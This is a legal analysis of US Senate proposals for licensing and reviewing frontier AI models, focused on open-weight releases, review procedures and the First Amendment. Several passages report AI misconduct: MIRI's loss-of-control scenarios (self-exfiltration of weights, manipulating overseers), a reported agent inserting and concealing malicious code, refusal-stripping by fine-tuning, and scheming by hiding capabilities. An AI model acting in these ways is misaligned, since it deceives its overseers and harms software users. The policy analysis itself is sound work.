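For open weights, this amounts to a ceiling on capability. If a model gave real help with growing a dangerous virus, a company that hosted it might get a license to serve drug makers whose identity it had checked, or to offer the public a version that blocked questions about viruses. A company that wanted to post the weights would have to keep them private, however useful the model was otherwise. The licensing body would evaluate only the safeguards against the four threats, so it couldn't make an exception for a model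 with great medical promise. It also couldn't hold back a model that was merely good at fraud or harassment, the kind of harm that Blumenthal and Hawley had complained about to Meta.

The senators wanted to sort AI models themselves, not their uses, and even a harmless frontier model would need a license. Some news reports blurred this distinction. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, wrote that high-risk "uses" of AI would need federal vetting, and KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* likened the tiers to the European Union's AI regulations, whose risk categories mostly depend on what people use a system for. The senators' approach suits open weights better than one based on uses, since a developer can't control what people do with a model after they download it.

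KSL was right that the letter has few specifics. The senators didn't define low risk or say whether Congress or the licensing body would draw the tiers, or whether safeguards could move a model into a lower tier. The evaluation would test for "sufficient safeguards", but the tiers depend on a model's risk. These two tests would usually give similar results for a hosted model but could give opposite results for open weights. A developer could train a model to refuse every question about pathogens, pass the evaluation easily and publish the weights, and someone else could then remove the refusals within days. At the 2023 hearing, Hassan described a researcher who had told senators that his team needed only $800 and a few hours to get instructions for developing a biological weapon out of Meta's AI.

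MIRI argued that if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, evaluators should treat the model as if it had no safety fine-tuning. MIRI considered monitoring a model's inputs and outputs more effective than fine-tuning, but a developer can do this only while it hosts the model. Under this approach, hardly any safeguard would qualify an open model for a lower tier. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might be a partial exception because it is harder to reverse, although a determined user could add the material back. MIRI's approach seems clearly right for open weights, because otherwise the license would depend on safeguards that users may remove within a week of release.

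The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but thought AI added danger by putting it in a single tool that non-experts could use. This suggests that they cared about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If so, the licensing body could approve a powerful open model once anyone could download a Chinese equivalent. The outline doesn't say whether foreign developers would need a license.

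Tiers have an advantage over a yes-or-no license. An official who isn't sure about a model could let the developer host it for vetted customers, watch what happens for six months, and then consider an open release. If new dangers appeared, the official could tighten the license while the developer still controlled the weights. But "vetted customers" would need a careful definition. If the definition allowed developers to give customers the weights, the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did.

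A license to publish could also conflict with the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal paper on restricting the release of dangerous models, argues that policymakers must choose rules that courts will uphold and that are unlikely to prompt lawsuits. If courts treated weights as speech, a license requirement would resemble a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, and courts are especially suspicious of those. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to block a film and bear the burden of proof there. The senators' outline has no deadline for decisions and no right of appeal, so Congress would probably have had to add both.

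### Four candidates for the licensing body

The senators offered four choices for the body that would run the system. Whichever Congress chose, they wanted it staffed by AI scientists and engineers, along with weapons and cybersecurity specialists, possibly on loan from other agencies.

The senators proposed modeling an interagency body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments, led by the Treasury, review foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. Such a body could bring in specialists on all four threats. CFIUS also regularly negotiates conditions with companies, which would suit a tiered license. But it works by consensus, so a single worried department could delay an open release for a long time. CFIUS can also act after a deal has closed, as it did in 2019 when it pressed the Chinese company Kunlun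 to sell Grindr, a dating app Kunlun had already bought. Nobody can undo the publication of weights this way, so a body for AI would need firmer control in advance than CFIUS usually has.

The Commerce Department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could write the tests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already licenses exports. It would probably have been the existing agency most favorable to open release. In 2024 another part of the department found too little evidence to restrict open weights, and the department's export rule of January 2025 exempted them. Staffing was a weakness, because a shortage would delay licenses. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the 2023 hearing that the bureau had only 300 people. A single Chinese memory-chip company reportedly had 800 working on alternatives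 to American technology.

The Energy Department has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with classified information. It is the obvious choice for testing models' nuclear capability, since an evaluator needs to know weapons secrets to recognize when a model has worked one out. The department also administers the rules on nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act, which can apply to information that private citizens produce themselves. In 1979 the federal government used that law to get a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. An agency with this background would probably be stricter about publication than Commerce, though the case also shows that a ban achieves little once the information is out.

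The senators' last option was to create a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing one. It could concentrate on AI safety without also having to promote American business or maintain nuclear weapons. But it would have to build a staff of scarce experts from scratch, and Murdick had warned at the hearing that new organizations easily make mistakes when they get a lot of money at once. Congress would also have to decide what rules applied before the agency opened, because if the license requirement took effect first, nobody could lawfully release a frontier model, open or closed.

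Alstott had also suggested the Department of Homeland Security, but Romney said it already had a lot to do, and the senators left it off their list. They chose Commerce for the bill they introduced with Hassan that December, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

### Responses to the framework

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024. The medical imaging division of AdvaMed (2024), a trade association for medical device companies, supported the framework because it covered only frontier models, and asked the senators to keep that limit. Makers of scanners had little reason to train models above 10^26 operations, so the framework was unlikely to affect them. BSA, a trade group for software companies, made a similar request in 2026, when it asked Congress to aim frontier safety rules at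 material national security risks and exempt less advanced models.

Companies with more at stake in AI had opposed licensing since before the framework. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that IBM and Google preferred to have existing agencies regulate AI, each in its own field, and that IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Some people feared that licensing would hurt open-source models first, because a license needs a single responsible party and open projects are decentralized. That objection is strong for volunteer projects but much weaker for models above 10^26 operations, which only a rich organization could afford to train in 2024. Such an organization can apply for a license, though it might still object that the license would forbid the release it wants.

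In June 2024 Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, restated the company's opposition to licensing. He told reporters, including Roll Call, that a large community of developers can find dangers in an open model better than one company inspecting its own product. IBM compared its approach to Linux, the open-source operating system. Instead of licensing, Padilla wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. The Linux comparison works well for accidental flaws, because users want the repaired version. But someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the dangerous version of a model, no matter how many people have found the problem.

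The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted Congress to require thorough testing of advanced models with open weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the senators' framework an excellent first step. Its main criticism was that the framework covered misuse by terrorists and hostile states but left out loss of control, in which a model acts dangerously even though its user means no harm. Such a model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own weights to another computer, or manipulate the people in charge of it. MIRI recommended testing for this behavior during training as well as before release, since a model could cause harm inside the company that built it. It also wanted outside audits, so that developers would not be evaluating their own models.

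MIRI's concern has since become less speculative. A 2026 Tech Policy Press commentary, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a British government finding that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. The 2024 framework would not have clearly required the licensing body to test for such behavior before approving an open release.

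## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

In December 2024 Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Hassan, dropped the tiers from their framework and turned it into a bill, S. 5616. Instead of requiring a license, the bill would let a developer release a frontier model unless a Commerce Department official had prohibited it. The bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so posting weights would go through the same review as launching a chatbot. The official's only express power would be to prohibit deployment.

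An official might think a model is safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish. The bill has no tier for that case, though the framework did. The official could probably get the same result by prohibiting the release and then accepting a plan from the company to host the model behind filters. If the company insisted on publishing the weights, the official could only approve or refuse.

### The AI Safety Review Office

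The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An under secretary, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have led the office and would have needed experience in national security, but not necessarily in AI. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

The Under Secretary would coordinate with the Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments and five specialized agencies: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Each would lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The senators' announcement, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office,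 compares the reviews to those of CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign investments. But CFIUS decides by consensus, while the bill would let the Under Secretary decide alone, subject to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

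As under the framework, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The senators added radioactive materials to the fields covered and kept the compute threshold fixed. The Commerce Department would recommend changes every two years based on what models could do, but only Congress could adopt them.

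The definition ends by requiring that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". An unreleased model has no outside users, so a literal reading would exempt every model the review is supposed to cover. A court would probably reject that reading because the review would then cover almost no models. The senators more likely wanted to exclude foreign models that Americans can't use. If so, a Chinese company that posts weights worldwide would owe the same evaluation and notice as Meta, although American officials would have trouble collecting a fine from it.

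### One release, from evaluation to appeal

Suppose a company is training a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to post the weights. During development, it would have to follow government standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and report how it did so. It would then evaluate the finished model with a test that the Under Secretary designed. In their announcement, the senators call this a "take-home test" because the company would run it on its own model.

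The test has to measure whether the model can produce outputs that raise CBRN or cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defines baseline risk as a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". If "a" here means "any", the baseline leaves out every covered model, and a company can't defend its release by pointing to another frontier model that already gives the same help. This would partly prevent a series of releases that each add only a little risk to the last. But the baseline would still include any model at or below 10^26 operations, so it would rise as smaller models improved.

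The company would send its results to the Under Secretary with a written notice of the release. The Under Secretary could then choose whether to open a review, which would have to end within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepted the notice. The bill has no deadline for accepting the notice, so an official could delay the start of the 90 days by repeatedly asking for a fuller one.

The reviewers would score the company's results against a standard rubric, decide whether the company had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had met the bill's other requirements. They wouldn't have to test the model themselves. They could demand any further materials they thought necessary, possibly including the model, but a busy office could decide based only on the company's own results.

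To prohibit deployment, the Under Secretary would have to find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, and tell the company within five days of finishing the review. The bill has no rule on whether to count safeguards that users can remove. It also mentions baseline risk only in the instructions for designing the test, not in the rubric or the standard for a prohibition. A company could reasonably argue that the baseline applies throughout, since measuring it would otherwise have little point, but the senators should have repeated it in the rubric and the standard.

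The Under Secretary would have to explain any prohibition. The company could then ask for a rereview, which the Under Secretary would have to finish within 90 days, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days. A company that did both in turn might wait about nine months from the accepted notice to the final decision. The bill doesn't mention court appeals, but federal law generally allows companies to challenge final agency decisions in court.

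The senators promised "a presumption of approval" in their announcement, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. The phrase doesn't appear in the bill. The veto has a similar effect, because release stays lawful if the Under Secretary does nothing, but the bill has no rule favoring the developer once a review has begun.

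### Publishing before the review ends

The bill gives the office up to 90 days to review a model but doesn't expressly require the developer to wait, although FedScoop reported that developers would have to give the office that time. A developer must evaluate its model and notify the Under Secretary, and it may not deploy a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. On that wording, a company could send its notice and post the weights on the same day.

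A later prohibition would stop the company from offering the file, but it wouldn't bind people who repost unmodified copies, because the bill defines deployment as an action by a developer.

The bill arguably implies that a developer must wait for the review before deploying a model. The senators called the process "pre-deployment review", and it concerns a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which doesn't describe a company that has already deployed it. But the bill makes deploying a prohibited model a crime, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The senators could also have included an express waiting period, as merger law does.

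The Commerce Department could probably require developers to give notice early enough for a full review before release. The bill lets the Secretary set timelines for several of the developers' duties, including the notice, so a regulation could set the deadline at 100 days before release. But the Secretary wouldn't have to issue that regulation, and if one did, a company might object that Congress had authorized the department to set deadlines for paperwork, not to delay releases.

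Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Violating any other requirement would bring a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law. A company that published its weights without telling the government would risk fines but not prison, because the Under Secretary would not yet have prohibited the model. A developer that expected a prohibition would therefore have an incentive to publish first.

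The bill doesn't specify how many days of fines a company would owe for one publication. If the violation ended when the company filed the missing evaluation, filing a week late would bring at most $7 million in fines, a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If the violation lasted as long as copies circulated, the fines might continue indefinitely.

The review would also have started late, because the Under Secretary would have had a year after enactment to write the test, the rubric and the regulations. Until then, developers would have had no official test to run. The bill would have let every release through during that time, whereas a similar delay under a licensing law could have blocked them all.

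### A duty to secure weights that will be public

The bill would also require developers to protect their weights from theft. CISA, working with the NSA, NIST and the Under Secretary, would write or select cybersecurity standards "to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights", and every developer of a covered model would have to follow them. The bill has no exception for developers who intend to give their weights away. Taken alone, this duty might forbid open release, because a developer can't safeguard weights that anyone may download.

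Reading the security duty as a ban on open release fits badly with the rest of the bill. The senators listed open-source release as a form of deployment and created a review to decide which deployments to prohibit. If the security duty already banned open release, there would be no point in reviewing it. It makes more sense to require a company to guard the weights until it lawfully publishes them, as the framework would have done. But CISA would need to write this into the standards. Otherwise a cautious lawyer could warn a company that publishing might cost it $1 million a day, even if the Under Secretary had no objection to the model.

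### Fine-tuners as frontier developers

Under the bill, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, including an individual, is a developer. A fine-tuned version almost certainly stays above the compute threshold, because its total includes the compute used to train the original.

Under the bill, a hospital that downloaded an open frontier model and fine-tuned it on its own records would become a frontier developer. It would have to follow the red-teaming standards, secure its version even though anyone could download the original, and report to the Under Secretary on both. Before sharing its version with another hospital, it would have to run the government's test for weapons and cyber capability and submit the results. A student who posted a version fine-tuned to write better Welsh would have the same duties.

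The senators had a good reason to cover fine-tuners. Someone who strips the refusals out of an approved model and posts the result has made something more dangerous than the model the government reviewed. If the law covered only the original developer, the Under Secretary would have no power over the stripped version. But far more people fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A $50 million office could not review all their versions and would not have to, since review is optional, but these people would still have to meet the evaluation and notice requirements. Many would probably ignore the law or stop sharing their work.

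California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning, so small changes would not have made someone the developer of a new covered model. Copying that rule into the federal bill would exempt a hospital or student that makes small changes to a model, but it would also exempt a person who strips out the refusals, because that takes very little computing. A rule against knowingly publishing a frontier model with its safeguards removed would be better targeted.

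### Reception

Groups that wanted federal oversight of frontier AI welcomed the bill. Jason Green-Lowe, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), said the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". He conceded that it came too late to pass in that Congress and called it a blueprint for the next one. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a major step forward".

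Both groups credited the office with somewhat more than the bill does. The Center for AI Policy described a team of 50 technical experts who would review models, but 50 is only the limit on staff hired outside civil service rules. MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, describes the office as evaluating and testing models itself, but the bill assigns that job to developers. The statement also presents the bill as a safeguard against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The office could study that danger, but it could prohibit a model only for CBRN or cyber risks.

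In May 2023, before the bill existed, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* predicted that licenses would slow innovation, burden new companies with compliance costs and help China catch up. Delay is a weaker objection to a veto than to a license. The objection about compliance costs still applies, particularly for people who fine-tune models. The argument about China is strongest for open weights, because an American prohibition would not stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model instead.

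Romney presented the bill as "a starting point for discussion", which was realistic because the Congress was about to end and he was about to retire.

### Are model weights speech?

A developer whose release the Under Secretary prohibited could sue under the First Amendment. It would argue that publishing weights is speech, that the prohibition censors this speech in advance, and that the danger to national security isn't great or certain enough to justify it. If weights aren't speech, most of this argument fails.

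The First Amendment objection to regulating open models was already familiar when the senators introduced their bill. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department, argued that the amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of these models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised that the government might need to tailor its rules on open models to comply with the amendment.

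The case for protecting weights as speech starts with a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, even as instructions in plain English. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that this licensing violated his freedom of speech. Bernstein had written Snuffle as source code, the human-readable text of a program, which a computer must translate into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before running it. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and they refused to withdraw protection just because the code could also be used to operate a computer.

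The ruling was narrow and fits model weights poorly. The judges ruled only on source code and wrote that much software surely isn't expressive. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component it needed to encrypt anything, so it was plainly meant for people to read, unlike a file of weights. The decision also isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 for rehearing by a larger panel, which never ruled.

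The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which remains in force, extended First Amendment protection to source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It also held that a program's function matters only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating the program. This approach is more favorable to developers, but extending it to weights would require people who can read weights as musicians read a score.

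Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concludes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights mainly instruct a machine. He argues that anyone with basic Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert can't interpret its weights by reading them.

Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech merely because researchers learn a lot from studying them, as a developer might claim. He draws on an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that the best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand over a padlock, and that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If teaching people about itself were enough to make a thing speech, everything would be speech. This refutes the simplest version of "code is speech", but it doesn't show that weights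 carry no other message.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, treats a language model's weights as data that encode a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection and how much to emphasize each part. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity. Paradis argues that training a model on Fox News transcripts rather than MSNBC's is a similar choice. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the pits on a CD either.

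The comparison with a CD seems weak, because a CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces answers that nobody selected. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein note that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. Paradis's point about curation is better, and it would be very strong against a law that punished a model's political slant, but S. 5616 would let the Under Secretary require tests only for CBRN and cyber risks. Paradis also limits his argument to language models, so it wouldn't clearly protect a covered model built to design proteins.

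The newest appeals decision favors the government. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to send them to residents without a manufacturer's license. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." The judges dismissed the suit because the company had not given enough facts to show that its files were expressive.

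A developer of weights would have to meet the same test, and could try to do so with evidence about curation and research. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit had rejected the *Junger* approach and that the appeals courts now disagree.

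Some supporters of a First Amendment defense also want better arguments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed "'code is speech' copium" in a comment quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* on the blog thezvi. He urged lawyers to look for cases in which creating, distributing or using frontier AI is clearly a form of expression.

Users' rights may provide grounds for a First Amendment challenge to the bill. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI model. Salib holds that a model's outputs aren't protected speech, but accepts that the First Amendment gives some, though weaker, protection to tools that help people speak or listen. Rozenshtein also accepts that users may have some right to use models, as they have a right to play video games, but points out that most people use hosted models and don't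 need the weights. His point would answer a challenge to a ban on open release alone. A prohibition under S. 5616 would also cover hosted access, so the senators made their bill harder to defend by dropping the tiers.

### Is a prohibition a prior restraint?

If publishing weights is speech, a prohibition would raise the same prior-restraint problem as the framework's license. *Governing AI R&D* distinguishes a direct ban on publishing particular information, which courts almost never allow, from a permit system, which they may allow with enough safeguards. A permit system needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

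The encryption rules failed a similar test in *Bernstein*. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

S. 5616 does better in most respects. The Under Secretary could act only on CBRN and cyber risks and would have to use a rubric. The review, the rereview and the appeal would each have a 90-day limit, and the bill does not bar developers from going to court. Its main weakness is that the developer, not the government, would have to go to court. The Under Secretary could prohibit a release without a judge's approval, whereas in *Freedman*, the film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court. Congress could fix this by requiring the government to seek a court's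 approval within a few days.

The optional review creates another legal problem because courts distrust laws that let officials choose which speakers to burden. Under this bill, an Under Secretary could review every model from a company that had criticized the administration and none from a company that had supported it. Requiring review of every model would remove that danger. If Congress also made every developer wait for the result, the bill would be effective for open weights, but the veto would start to work like a license, and courts would probably examine it more strictly.

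The government might not need these safeguards, because courts don't require them for content-neutral permit rules, which don't depend on what the speaker says. The government would argue that its rule is content-neutral because it objects to what a model can do. The developer would answer that officials judge a chatbot by reading its answers about pathogens, which is judging content. *Governing AI R&D* considers either ruling possible and advises lawmakers to prepare for both.

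### Does national security justify it?

If the rule is content-neutral, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. If it's content-based, the court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a much closer fit.

Courts have mostly used intermediate scrutiny for software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that code for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the code did. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would apply the same reasoning to weights. They compare restricting weights to banning outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

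Intermediate scrutiny still requires evidence. The *Junger* judges insisted that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule actually reduce them. S. 5616 would greatly help the government show that the harms are real, because the Under Secretary would have test results for the particular model, measured against what a person could do without one. Those results would be far better evidence than the forecasts on which the framework rested.

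The government might find it harder to show that a prohibition reduces the harm. Leaving other frontier models out of the baseline guards against a gradual rise in risk, but it also means the Under Secretary could prohibit a model when an equally dangerous one was already available from a Chinese website. The government would then have to explain to a judge what the prohibition achieved, and it could lose the case.

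Strict scrutiny would be more demanding, though Paradis notes that laws touching national security have sometimes survived it. The hardest test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to *Governing AI R&D*, that case requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The damage from a model that helps with a pathogen might not qualify, because it would also depend on someone downloading the model, getting the materials and succeeding in the laboratory.

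*Governing AI R&D* therefore relies more on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, even without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. An open model with dangerous capabilities would also give terrorists resources they lack. But the charity wanted to work directly with the designated groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. A developer who posts weights for everyone is closer to the independent speaker, so the government would probably do better to rely on its test results.

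## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and would fine anyone who released such a model without taking part. The bill includes neither the license they had proposed in 2023 nor the veto in S. 5616. It counts publishing weights as a release, but it doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could lawfully publish a model that had done badly on all of them.

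### Who would have to take part

The U.S. Senate's text defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike S. 5616, it sets no condition on a model's purpose, so it would cover a weather model trained with that much computation. Neither bill would cover a small model trained only to design viruses.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a trade-press article, presents this as a way to adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The process would be slow, because the resolution would have to go through the same steps as a new bill.

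The senators also didn't address distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. A company could keep a model above the threshold on its own servers, use it to train a smaller one with far less computing, and post the smaller model's weights. The bill leaves unclear whether the larger model's computing would count toward the smaller one's total.

A covered developer is any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. S. 5616 would have treated a hospital that lightly fine-tunes an open model as a frontier developer, but the word "substantially" probably excludes it here. Removing a model's refusals also takes little computing but has a large effect, so a court would have to decide whether that change is substantial. Someone who has downloaded open weights might also count as owning a copy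 of the system, and might then have to join the program before reposting it.

Each developer would have to participate in the program and hand over, on request, the materials the program needs. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of how the developer trained it. Nobody could lawfully deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements.

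The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, the maximum for most violations under S. 5616. There is no prison term. The senators didn't specify who would bring a case or how a court should choose a figure above the minimum. Biometric Update thought the fine would probably stop even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. That seems right for a hosted model, since the fine would grow for as long as customers could use it. With open weights, the violation might end as soon as the developer joined the program, so a developer that published first and joined a week later might pay little more than it would for filing late under S. 5616.

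### No pass mark

The bill would bar a person from deploying a model unless "that person is in compliance" with the two duties. A developer that met both could therefore deploy its model whatever the tests found. The program would give the developer a formal report on the model's risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the developer could ignore the recommendations. The Secretary could not prohibit a release or attach conditions to it.

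Several press accounts described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that developers would pay for every day a model operated without "government clearance". The bill has no safety criteria or clearance procedure. Biometric Update called the testing "pre-market approvals", though it described the duties correctly. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* was more accurate, but wrote that a developer would have to show that its product complied with the program, when the text requires compliance only from the developer.

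*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement of the bill from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a program that would bring transparency by making developers submit product information before deployment. Hawley wanted Congress and the public to be "better informed about potential risks".

The bill requires a developer to provide information only "on request", so a developer doesn't have to tell the Secretary of Energy that it has finished a model or plans to release one. A company that already belonged to the bill's testing program and had answered every request could argue that it was free to post a new model's weights before the Department of Energy knew the model existed. But the program must collect data on each "given advanced AI system", which it can't do if developers don't disclose new models. A court might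 therefore hold that participating includes submitting each new model for testing. Congress could settle the matter by requiring notice a fixed number of days before release.

A bad test result could still lead the government to use its powers under another law. If a model revealed secrets of nuclear weapon design, the Energy Department could ask the Justice Department to seek a court order under the Atomic Energy Act, as the government did against *The Progressive* in 1979. For other dangers, Energy could warn the Commerce Department, which controls exports, although the exclusion for published software would be an obstacle. The developer would also have to consider how it would explain publishing the model after an official warning if someone then used it in an attack.

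### How testing could delay a release

The bill could be read more strictly because it doesn't define "participate". The Department of Energy might decide that a developer hasn't participated until the testers have finished and delivered the formal report. It would then be unlawful to publish the weights before that point.

The 2025 bill sets no deadline for the tests, while S. 5616 would have limited each stage of review to 90 days. The 2025 bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News noted. Classified testing requires secure computers and staff with security clearances, so a queue could form quickly. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more data. Release would stay unlawful until the agency acted, so the program would work much like a licensing requirement while the developer waited.

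Some of the wording favors developers. The program must "offer" testing, an odd word for testing that developers must complete before release, and the measures for containing risks are only "recommended". The bill also gives the Secretary no general power to write binding rules. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges should decide what an unclear law means without deferring to the agency that runs it. The Department of Energy would therefore struggle to defend a rule that developers must pass the tests to count as participating.

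A developer could also ask a court to order an agency to finish work it has unreasonably delayed. If courts treated weights as speech, the lack of a deadline would seriously weaken the government's case, because *Freedman*, the film censorship case, requires a censor to decide quickly. An indefinite hold would probably not survive a lawsuit, but a delay of several weeks might, and many companies would accept one to avoid a fight with the department testing their next model.

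The Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but the ban on deploying models without participating in it has no separate start date and would apply immediately. A strict reading would block every frontier release, even of harmless models, until the program opened. A court would more likely hold that a developer complies if there is no program to join yet. The same question would arise again after seven years, when the program would end unless Congress renewed it, because the ban has no end date.

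### What the testers would look for

S. 5616 would have let its official act only on CBRN and cyber risks. S. 2938 doesn't name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at all. Energy would instead estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines as any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the United States government will weaponize the system;
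- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

Help with a biological weapon would usually count as a risk of weaponization, but that category also depends on who might use the model. A lone American planning a nerve-agent attack on one building might not be an "adversary of the United States Government", although his attack could kill as many people as a terrorist group's. Many cyberattacks would count as threats to critical infrastructure, which federal law limits to systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy or public health. A model that helped criminals break into small businesses might not count as such a threat.

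Other items are extremely broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that swears at a customer after its developer told it to stay polite would meet this definition. The harms in the clause on labor markets would be hard to test for in a laboratory, since a model's effect on jobs depends on its price, its buyers and what competing models can do. The clause also joins its three harms with "and", so it could be read literally as requiring a model to cause all three.

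The list also has no baseline for comparison. S. 5616 would have measured what a model adds to what a person could do without one. Under this bill, the Department of Energy could report a high risk of weaponization even for a model that adds nothing to the open models already available. Almost any capable open-weight model would carry some risk of weaponization, because foreign adversaries can download it as easily as anyone else.

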